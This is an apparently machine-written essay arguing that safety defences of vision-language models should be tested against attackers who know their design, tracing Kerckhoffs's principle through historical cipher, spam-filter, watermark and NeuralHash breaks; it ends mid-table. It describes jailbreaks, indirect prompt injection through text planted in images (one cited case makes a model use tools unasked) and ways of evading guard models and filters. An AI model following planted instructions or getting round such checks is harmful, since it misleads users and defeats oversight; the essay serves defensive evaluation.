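# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Adaptive Attackers as a Standard for Testing the Safety Defences of Vision-Language Models

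## Vision-language models and the defences placed around them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents and charts, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers try to keep these models from producing harmful output, such as instructions for violence. Any measure with that purpose is a safety defence, whether they train it into the model or place it around the model. Researchers commonly test a defence by running a collection of attacks against it and counting how many succeed.

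Security engineers judge a cipher or a lock by a stricter rule, which assumes that the attacker knows how it works and lacks only the key, a small secret that the owner can replace. The rule is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer. Applying it to vision-language models means testing their defences against people who have studied those defences. Following one request through a model is the easiest way to see what such people would study.

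### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user photographs the label of a cleaning product and asks whether it is safe to use with bleach. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the list for Google's Gemma 4 models has 262,000 entries. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long row of numbers it can compute with. The photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. There is no list in which to look up a photograph, so the system needs another way to turn the pixels into vectors of the same kind.

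Most current VLMs process images with three components in a chain, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the pixels into vectors. A much smaller network, the projector, converts those into vectors the language model can take as input. The language model then processes them together with the text.

The Gemma 4 report gives a small example in which the software scales an image to 96 by 192 pixels and cuts it into 72 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder computes a vector for each square, and a pooling step merges each block of nine neighbouring vectors into one, leaving eight for the language model. Real settings allow up to 1,120 vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges blocks of four instead. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896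 pixels takes up 784 places in that model's input.

From here on the model treats picture and question as one sequence. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the arrangement as ordinary language modelling in which some of the input tokens happen to be visual, while the output is text only. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

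p(y | v, t) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | v, t, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here v stands for the image vectors, t for the text vectors and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Each new token depends on the whole picture, the whole question and the answer tokens before it. The arithmetic doesn't mark the picture as material to look at or the question as an instruction to follow. A model has to learn that distinction in training, and may learn it only partly or not at all.

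Some recent models depart from the three-part chain. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no image encoder. It cuts the picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each with a single matrix multiplication. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns pictures, much like words, into codes from a fixed vocabulary. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens.

### Where the defences act

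*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) sorts VLM defences into filters on input and output, safety instructions in the prompt, training of the model, and suppression of unsafe text as the model writes. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) uses the same division. Each kind of defence acts at a different point in the processing of the cleaning-product question.

An operator can clean or re-encode the photograph before it reaches the encoder. Software may smooth out fine pixel noise, mask parts of the picture, or replace the whole picture with a written description. These measures mainly target perturbations, which are changes to pixel values, often too small to see, made to alter the model's response. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, review such measures for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and report that changes of 1/255 of the pixel range are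 enough to make its predictions collapse. Cleaning leaves the model unchanged, but smoothing strong enough to destroy a perturbation may also destroy the small print on the label.

A guard model, which is a separate classifier, can also check requests before the VLM answers, or check the VLM's outputs, and block anything it labels unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images and identifies the category of any harm it detects. Meta made it by pruning and retraining Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Such a guard is a neural network that processes images, like the VLM it protects, so an attacker can look for weaknesses in both.

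A guard's input matters as much as its accuracy. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging an image alone, an image with its question, and an image with its question and answer. An image of a cleaning product's label is harmless alone, but with a question about bleach it could come from a careful householder or from someone who hopes to make a toxic gas, and the answer may warn of the danger or explain how to make the gas. Some guards receive only text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that one such guard blocked 100 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none when the same words were sent as images.

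Operators can also put a protective system prompt, which is a standing instruction, before the user's question. The simplest version tells the model to decline harmful requests. In a version built by Ren and colleagues, a classifier assigns the request to one of 45 categories, and the software then adds rules for that category and tells the model to refuse, redirect or proceed. In both versions, the instruction is text in the same sequence as the user's question, and it works only if the model follows it. Ren and colleagues note that defences of this kind are often less effective against complex attacks than training is.

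Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses to such requests, or reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so there is no separate component that an operator could switch off. Refusal training matters a great deal for models with public weights, because anyone can run them without a filter. Google tested Gemma 4 with its safety filters off to measure the behaviour of the model alone. Ren and colleagues point to a shortage of good safety data that combine images and text, which limits how much of this training covers images.

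A guard model may also check the answer. Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, and *PGuard* (Alibaba, 2026) points out that checking only the finished text is therefore too late. One way to check the text earlier is to run a separate guard repeatedly during the answer, which takes extra computing time. PGuard instead reads the internal values that the VLM computes anyway and produces risk scores as the text appears. It flags a token when the estimated probability of some category of harm passes a threshold, and it adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. The operator sets the thresholds, and a lower one catches more harm but also flags more harmless answers.

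A deployed service may combine several of these measures, so its refusals may come from more than one source. Zhang and colleagues separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it by counting the fixed sentence that the guard returns. A user who sees only a refusal finds it harder to tell which defence stopped the request.

### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

The user may be the attacker. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safety defences are meant to prevent. The user chooses both the image and the text, sees the answer, and can try again with a different input.

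In other cases, a third party plants text or a perturbation in an image on a web page, in a document or on a product, and an innocent user shows it to a VLM. The householder with the cleaning product might photograph a label with text instructing the model to recommend a particular brand or leave out a warning. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, treats it separately from attacks that a user types in directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) likewise separates jailbreaks from attacks that take control of what a model does, and cites a case in which an altered image caused a model to use tools such as a calendar without the user asking it to.

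A defence against jailbreaks may do little against instructions planted in an image. Refusal training and guard models are designed to stop harmful content, and a planted instruction to praise one brand of cleaner contains none. The attacker also usually does not know what the user will ask and may never see the answer. This leaves less chance to correct a failed attempt than in a jailbreak, although the attacker can still rehearse on another copy of the model.

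### What the attacker knows and can reach

A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities and access. A threat model for the cleaning-product service might describe a customer with an ordinary account who wants directions for making a poison, has read a public description of the guard model, sees only the service's responses, and has the resources for a thousand attempts.

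White-box attackers see the model's weights and internal values, so they can calculate how changing any pixel would shift the answer. Researchers use them to estimate the worst case. Black-box attackers see only the model's responses to their inputs. They learn by trial and error, or they prepare an attack on a model they control and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues add an intermediate, grey-box level for attackers who have part of the system. This level is realistic for VLMs because developers reuse published components. Qwen3-VL's image encoder, for instance, started out as SigLIP-2, whose weights are public. Of the 65 studies whose results Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix them.

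Having access to a model is different from knowing its defences. The customer in the example has black-box access but knows how the guard works. A researcher may have all of a VLM's weights and still not know what filter a company has put in front of the model.

### How a static test produces a score

Researchers usually measure these defences by the attack success rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines it as the share of all conversations that are jailbroken. Other papers use the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in several attempts, which gives a higher figure for the same defence, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a rate.

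A person, a rule or another model must also judge whether an answer was harmful, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeated requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when judged by a rule that looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when judged by a model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that a judge may err more often on one system's answers than on another's, which can make the less safe system look safer.

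A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so testers also measure false refusals, in which harmless requests are blocked or declined. An overly strict filter might wrongly refuse the question about bleach, for example. The rate can also be low because a model is unable to follow the requests. Ren and colleagues count irrelevant or meaningless answers separately, and in their tests Llama 3.2 Vision gave harmful answers to only 6% of harmful requests but failed to follow 73% of them.

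Most of these measurements come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. The invented figures below show how a new filter might perform on such a test.

| Attacks in the collection | Attempts | Harmful answers without the filter | Harmful answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain text | 200 | 10 | 0 |
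| Harmful request inside the image | 200 | 110 | 2 |
| Image with a perturbation | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| All attacks | 500 | 180 (36%) | 10 (2%) |

Suppose also that false refusals rose from 4 to 14 in 200 harmless questions, or from 2% to 7%. The developer could fairly report that the filter cut attack success per attempt from 36% to 2% with moderate inconvenience to ordinary users. The margin of error around the 2% would run from roughly 1% to 4%, provided that future attacks resemble the collected ones in kind and proportion.

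Attackers have no reason to keep to that condition. Anyone who saw the table would send only perturbed images, which succeed 8% of the time. If each attempt succeeded independently, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one harmful answer. This attack only requires choosing images from the existing collection. An attacker who obtained the filter, or a good description of it, could design new images to get past it, which would make the attack adaptive. We can therefore infer little from a score of 2% about how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

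## What Kerckhoffs's principle says, and the argument built on it

The practice of planning for an attacker who has studied the defence comes from military cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out the rule in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article published in a French military journal in January and February 1883. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), cryptographers of the time mainly wanted a secure way to use the telegraph.

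### An army with telegraphs and weak ciphers

Kerckhoffs wrote that French professors were recommending wartime ciphers whose key a moderately experienced codebreaker could find in under an hour. He also told a story about an enciphered dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read the dispatch without it. His son read it within a few hours.

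Besides weak ciphers, armies faced the problem that their commanders had to share one system for years. Two friends who exchange a few letters can agree on a new method whenever they like, but an army's commanders cannot all change theirs at a given moment, and they may be captured with their papers. One French general wanted to give a cipher to every commander of a regiment, column or post. In practice the army, with rare exceptions, gave ciphers only to commanders-in-chief, which Kerckhoffs blamed on the need to keep the system secret. If many officers held such a system, the army would risk losing it in every engagement one of them fought in.

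He therefore listed six requirements for a military cipher:

1. The enemy must be unable to break it in practice, even if a mathematician could break it in theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and its capture must do no harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without writing it down, and to change it when they wish.
4. It must work with the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
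6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted the last three requirements and that the first three were in dispute. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English reprint, that computers have since made the last three largely irrelevant. People now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle.

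### Why the rule against secrecy needs a key

Kerckhoffs's demand that a cipher survive capture covers only the material parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and apparatus. He expressly left out the key, which must stay secret because an enemy who has everything the recipient has can read whatever the recipient can read. The third requirement keeps the key small enough to memorise and easy to replace.

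In one of his examples, two correspondents agree on the word Champigny and number its letters in alphabetical order, with A as 1, C as 2, G as 3 and so on, which gives 241685379. They use that number to rearrange the alphabet, then replace each letter of the message with its counterpart in the new alphabet. An enemy who captured the manual would learn all of this except the word, so the army could keep the manual and choose another word. Losing a code dictionary, which lists a number or group of letters for each word or phrase, would do far more damage, because the army would have to compile a new one and get it to every user.

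A key alone does not make a cipher secure. Kerckhoffs considered ciphers of the Champigny type worthless because every letter has a fixed substitute. In French about one letter in five is an E, so a codebreaker can guess which symbol stands for E and work out the others from there. He called the freedom to change keys essential but "deceptive", because nobody should count on using it throughout a long campaign. Some officers argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, since orders in war soon lose their importance, and that a new key would make up for any weakness. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it may matter for much longer than a day. Once the enemy had recovered a key, they could also read every later message in that key immediately.

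Gantmann and Akhawe argue that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about replacing the key. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements together that any secret in a security system is a place where the system may break, so it should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

### Shannon's enemy and open design

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which was based on a confidential report of 1946. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a whole family of transformations. The key *i* selects one of them, Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the enciphered text E:

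E = TᵢM

He then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation in the family and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. The message is safe only because the sender might have chosen other keys. A system with only one key has no secrecy, since the enemy can reverse the transformation as the recipient does.

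Shannon expected readers to object that codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He answered first that the choice of system can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher the sender used can assign each a probability and proceed. Hiding the type adds very little uncertainty, because there are only three types, compared with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets for a simple substitution cipher. His second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He compared this to the theory of games, which assumes that an opponent discovers one's strategy. Cryptographers now call the short version, "the enemy knows the system", Shannon's maxim.

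Designers of communication and computer systems adopted similar assumptions. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, described a military network with safeguards in case some of the people cleared to use it were spies. The safeguards were meant to make information so hard to steal that it would not be worth the effort. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included "open design" among eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. They wrote that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Reviewers could then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users could check that it was good enough for their purposes. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

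They acknowledged in a footnote that although most specialists accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, some, especially those used to military security, still wanted to keep the design secret. A secret design might make a break-in more expensive and increase the attacker's risk of detection.

### A design rule, a testing rule and a publication policy

That footnote separates three ideas that people often confuse under Kerckhoffs's name, though a person can accept one and reject another. The design rule is that engineers should make security depend on the key. The testing rule is that evaluators should assume the attacker knows the design, and the publication policy is that owners should make the design public.

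Kerckhoffs applied the design rule to an improved cipher grille. A grille is a plate with holes through which the sender writes the letters of a message, turning the plate each time the holes are filled. An Austrian colonel's version seemed unbreakable to him, but he rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy. He objected to the consequences of its capture, and would have done so however well the grille performed in a test.

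*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the design rule to machine-learning defences by setting two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who sends queries must be unable to extract it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

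The testing rule concerns what the evaluators know, so it can be met while the design stays secret from the public. In 1993 the US government introduced SKIPJACK, a cipher whose design it kept classified to prevent manufacturers from using the cipher without an accompanying feature that preserved the government's ability to conduct lawful surveillance. Five experts from outside the government evaluated the algorithm's strength and published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). The government did not release the design until 24 June 1998, according to *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998). Until then, everyone else had to trust the reviewers' judgement.

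An AI company could similarly give outside testers its guard model's weights under a confidentiality agreement. Petitcolas's definition allows this, since it requires only that everything except the key "be considered public knowledge". He has also said that the method need not actually be public, as long as its designers treat it as public while creating it.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, shows what a publication policy adds. In a review of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, Smith (2012) notes that an open process refined AES and that the organisers published the tests and analyses that led to its selection. The US National Security Agency had resisted open cipher designs for decades, but it now uses AES for classified information. Kerckhoffs favoured something close to this policy. He wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach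 openly, that students could describe to anyone and that neighbouring countries could copy. His principle does not require such openness, but he thought it would also produce officers who understood codebreaking and made fewer mistakes with their keys.

Arguments for publication depend on who will examine a system and what they will do with what they find. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between open systems and closed ones, which are harder to examine. Hackers who exploit flaws tend to gain more than hackers who report them, so they are more willing to make the extra effort. With enough hackers, closed systems are more likely than open ones to suffer a successful attack before anyone fixes the flaw. Park and Park add that AI companies have defended the secrecy of their models with arguments like those for hiding other systems,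 a parallel that Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) examine at length in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Even someone who rejects this model, or thinks that publishing a particular filter would do more harm than good, has good reason to test the filter against people who know how it works.

### The argument for testing against informed attackers

The argument for holding VLM defences to Kerckhoffs's standard depends only on the testing rule and has four steps. In this argument, a defence is robust if it keeps attack success low against everyone its threat model covers, including people who adapt to it.

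1. Serious attackers will learn the design of a defence or infer it.
2. Defences that nobody has tested against informed attackers usually fail when they meet them.
3. Defences for vision-language models resemble those defences in the relevant ways.
4. Therefore, only tests against informed attackers support a claim that such a defence is robust.

Carlini and colleagues make much the same case for defences against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system err. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. They add that established attacks are a poor substitute for new ones, because researchers tuned them against earlier defences. An established attack may fail against a new defence simply because nobody has adapted it to that defence.

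Larger static tests do not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one directly. A tester who claims that no attack within the threat model will work can support that claim only by trying seriously to find one and failing.

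The argument is an induction from other defences, so evidence could weaken it at any step. Records of real attacks would count against premise 1, that attackers learn the design, if they showed that motivated people had worked on hidden defences for years without finding out how they operated, or that operators regularly replaced their defences before anyone could work them out. Shannon did not say how long "eventually" is, and a filter that its operator rebuilds every week might only have to withstand people who have had a week to study it. Kerckhoffs's reply to the officers who wanted four hours of secrecy still partly applies, because a jailbreak that gets past a filter may keep working for everyone who hears of it until the operator changes something. The records would also have to cover inference, not just leaks, because an attacker who never sees a description of a filter can still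 learn about it from what it blocks.

A list of broken defences cannot establish the "usually" in premise 2. Researchers choose which defences to attack and have more reason to publish a success than a failure, so such a list probably overstates how often defences break. Strong evidence against the premise would come from a team that selected a sample of defences before knowing the results, attacked each with full knowledge of its design, and found that most held up. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as failure, since a rise in attack success from 2% to 6% is much less serious than a rise to 90%. The argument would also be weaker if attackers who did not know a defence's design did just as well as those who did. Knowledge of the design would then not explain why the defences failed, and a broader collection of ready-made attacks might expose the weakness equally well.

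In premise 3, VLM defences resemble ciphers less closely than they resemble other machine-learning systems. If a cipher has no key, anyone who knows its method can read the message. Someone with a complete description of a safety filter still has to find an input that gets past it, much as an attacker has to search for an image that a classifier will mislabel. A jailbreak has to do more than cause a wrong label, though, because the answer it produces must actually be harmful. The operator of an online service may also notice thousands of suspicious attempts and close the account. These differences would count against the premise if informed attackers who regularly defeat classifier defences made little progress against VLM defences with comparable knowledge and effort. Other differences may favour the attacker, which would make a good score on a static test even less informative.

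Even if all three premises hold, passing an informed test would not prove that a defence is robust, because better attackers might succeed where the testers failed. The "only" in the conclusion also needs an exception for mathematical proof. A proof that no permitted change to an image alters a guard model's decision would be good evidence of robustness to those changes, even if nobody had tested the model with an attack.

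The conclusion also allows narrower claims. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that works on the text of a prompt before it reaches a language model. Its threat model distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know one is present but not the specific rule it uses, and those who know the rule and can optimise against it. The experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against unaware attackers, and the paper explicitly does not claim robustness against attackers who know the rule. Carlini and colleagues call protection against unaware attackers a bare minimum and see no justification for studying that threat model. This seems too harsh for a public service, where many users may copy jailbreaks they find online and stopping them has some value.

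## The security record before and after attackers learned the design

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument, that attackers learn how a defence works and that untested defences then usually fail, are claims about real systems. Some of the best-documented cases involve secret ciphers in transit cards and mobile phones. Spam filters, audio watermarks and image matching are closer to the safety defences of a VLM, because they too have to pick out particular content from everything else people send.

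### Two ciphers that their makers kept secret

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card for transit tickets and door passes, made by the chip company NXP. London's Oyster card used it. The card and the reader use a cipher called CRYPTO1 to prove to each other that they hold the same 48-bit key. NXP treated the cipher as a trade secret. In 2008, Nohl, Evans and colleagues reported in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that CRYPTO1's design had stayed undisclosed for 14 years, during which NXP and its predecessor shipped more than a billion units.

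The secrecy mattered because the key was short. A machine can try all of the about 281 trillion possible values of a 48-bit key, but only if the attacker knows the cipher. Nohl and colleagues recovered the design by photographing the layers of a chip under an ordinary microscope and using software to recognise its components. They worked out the rest by observing cards and readers communicate. An array of 64 reprogrammable chips could then try every key in under 50 minutes, and Nohl (2008) put the cost of such hardware at $100,000. Flaws in the design made that search unnecessary. For example, the card's supposedly random numbers repeated every 0.6 seconds, and an attacker who prepared tables in advance could find a key in minutes.

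Nohl and a colleague had announced their reconstruction at a Berlin conference in December 2007 but withheld some details, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). By 7 March 2008 a team at Radboud had reconstructed the cipher by studying how cards and readers responded to faulty authentication attempts, without examining the inside of a chip. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) explains that the team built a device for about €40 and guessed parts of the design from a related NXP cipher already described online. The team's best attack found a key in less than a second on ordinary hardware.

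Replacing the cards took much longer. ITSO, a British industry body, stopped the issue of new MIFARE Classic cards after 2009 but gave operators until the end of 2016 to withdraw the old ones, Electronic Payments International reported. According to NFC Times, London began moving Oyster to DESFire, a more expensive card in the same family. DESFire uses established ciphers.

A5/1, which encrypted calls on GSM mobile phones, had a similar history. Engineers designed it in 1987, and the industry kept it confidential. An outline reached an internet newsgroup in 1994, and researchers reconstructed the full design from a handset in 1999. Nohl and colleagues list it among the ciphers that people recovered by taking software apart. In 2000, cryptographers published attacks that could find a key within minutes on a personal computer, after a large computation done in advance. The industry introduced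 A5/3, a successor with a public specification, but many networks kept using A5/1 for years.

Both ciphers had been weak from the start, and disclosure allowed people to find and exploit the weaknesses. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, while the lack of outside review does harm later. But fourteen years of secrecy is a long time for a chip that sold for half a euro, when chips with larger keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. A bus company might reasonably think the secrecy was worthwhile, provided that nobody had broken the cipher in secret earlier.

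### Published ciphers and the timing of review

WEP, an encryption method for wireless networks, shows that publishing a design does not make it secure. The engineering body IEEE published it in a standard in 1997. WEP combined a secret key with a 24-bit number that was sent with each packet of data and was supposed to vary. There are only 16.8 million possible numbers, so a busy network has to reuse them. If a device picks them at random, a repeat is as likely as not after about 4,800 packets. An eavesdropper can then compare the two packets encrypted with the same number.

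In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a more serious flaw. Some of the numbers leaked information about the key, so an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work it out. Changing the key did not help for long, because the new key leaked in the same way. The industry introduced a replacement, WPA, in 2003 and a stronger one, WPA2, in 2004.

The designers of AES also published their work, but experts attacked it before anyone adopted it. The US standards agency NIST invited proposals in 1997 and accepted 15 candidates the following year. Cryptographers, including the designers of rival candidates, then spent about two years looking for weaknesses, and NIST chose the winner in October 2000. Nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. An attack from 2011 reduces the work of finding a 128-bit key by a factor of about four,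 which still leaves roughly 2¹²⁶ steps. Much of the hostile study of WEP came only after manufacturers had built it into their products.

SKIPJACK, a classified American cipher from 1993, survived disclosure fairly well. After the government released the design in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but they published no practical attack on the full cipher. Government cryptographers and five outside reviewers had seen the whole design before its release. The case therefore supports testing by informed experts, but not the idea that a design has to be public to be good.

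### What spammers could learn from a filter

A statistical spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. In the common "naive Bayes" version, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score of a message with words w₁, w₂ and so on as a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + ∑ᵢ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

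The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it, so a spammer can try to get under the threshold by adding enough of the latter.

The method was public, but spammers did not know the weights a particular filter had learned. The programmer Paul Graham argued in 2002 that they could not discover them, because the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work. Each user's correspondence thus served as something like a key. In August 2003, Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam and that the spammers' tricks were not working. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, found that most such filters levelled off at 99.9%.

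John Graham-Cumming tried to break POPFile, a spam filter he worked on himself, and presented the results at a conference in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words without feedback got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. He then gave the attacker feedback through a remote image that revealed when a message had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. The filter's weights failed the conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret, because an attacker could extract them with queries. Graham-Cumming nevertheless called the attack impractical, and a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images.

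Lowd and Meek used more data and compared attackers with different levels of knowledge. They trained two kinds of spam filter, each shared by all users, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but only in lists of about 850 or more. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam did much better. The best lists needed fewer than 150 words, but the source of text that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

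Filter developers could respond by retraining their filters. Lowd and Meek report that this helped, as does Graham-Cumming, who also recommended denying spammers any feedback. He concluded that attacks of this kind were real "but either impractical or defeatable". One attack he designed corrupted the filter's training with meaningless messages, and it needed 341,700 of them to get about 100 spam messages delivered.

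Retraining never solved the problem permanently, though, because spammers also supply much of the training data, as CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, pointed out on its blog. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that filtering had become a game of cat and mouse, which statistical filters were supposed to end. Filters remained useful throughout, but their developers had to keep updating them.

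### Watermarks attacked without documentation

Spammers at least knew in general how the filters worked. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to attack systems that it had not documented. Four of them were watermarks, slight changes to a recording that a device can detect but listeners are not supposed to notice. SDMI wanted music players to use the watermarks to reject songs copied against the rules.

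Contestants had about three weeks. For each watermark, they received one song with and without the mark, and a marked copy of a second song. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and could use an online checker to see whether they had succeeded. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that Craver, McGregor and colleagues defeated all four watermarks, and that the checker confirmed each result.

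The researchers learned some of the design as they worked. Comparing the two copies of one song suggested that the watermark consisted of faint echoes, and they then found a patent that seemed to describe it. The patent dated from 1999, so a description was public before the contest began. It added little to what they had already worked out, and their first successful attack on that watermark had required little knowledge of the scheme. They beat another watermark by adapting a distortion they had noticed while studying the first.

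Hiding the designs did not protect the watermarks, which supports the case against relying on secrecy. But the attackers succeeded without fully learning the designs, so knowledge of the designs cannot be the main explanation for the failures. Samples and a yes-or-no checker were enough. Users of a VLM service have something similar to the checker, because they can see whether each request is refused or answered.

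People disagreed about whether the altered songs sounded good enough, but the attacks on one watermark passed SDMI's later listening test. Craver and colleagues thought a real pirate would have had more information than the contestants. SDMI stopped work in 2001 without adopting any of the four watermarks.

### Apple's image-matching function

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people upload to its iCloud service. On each device, a neural network called NeuralHash would reduce a photo to a string of 96 bits, its hash. The hash was supposed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the photo. The device would compare the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images, without being able to determine whether there was a match.

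Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that contained no such material and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. It planned to require 30 matches before its servers could open any of an account's matching images, and calculated that fewer than one account in a trillion would exceed that threshold by mistake.

The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) reports that the network had been on iPhones since December 2020, though Apple had not published its details. The network seems to have attracted little attention for eight months. About two weeks after the announcement, someone published an implementation, and within hours someone else claimed to have produced two different images with the same hash. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) records Apple's reply that this was not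 the final version.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them white-box access. They tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photographs to match hashes in a stand-in database made from 20,580 pictures of dogs, and succeeded with 91%. The changes were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. The 91% is not directly comparable with Apple's three in 100 million, because the databases differed and the researchers aimed for nearby hashes. The main reason for the gap, however, is that nobody had designed Apple's test photographs to cause errors.

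Apple's one-in-a-trillion calculation has the same limitation. Requiring 30 matches protects strongly against accidents, but someone who can produce one false match can produce 30. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's plan for a second, independent hash on its servers, chosen to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then look at whatever remained. Given this plan, the security writer Bruce Schneier was too harsh when he complained in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple never seemed to have considered how attackers would treat the system as a whole. Struppek and colleagues attacked only the hash function on the device, so we cannot tell from their result how many innocent users an attacker could have framed.

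Evasion, in which someone alters a prohibited image so that it no longer matches, is closer to a jailbreak. The second hash would not have prevented evasion, because Apple's servers would have applied it only to images that had already matched. Struppek and colleagues found that slight perturbations, and even standard image edits, could change the hash. The main countermeasure Educated Guesswork could think of was to keep NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outside researchers could inspect the code. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The system had also drawn strong privacy objections, so the technical attacks alone do not explain the decision.

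### Why some ciphers last and filters need revising

The owners of these systems still had a secret to keep after outsiders learned how the systems worked. The table shows how much replacing that secret helped.

| System | Remaining secret | Effect of replacing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
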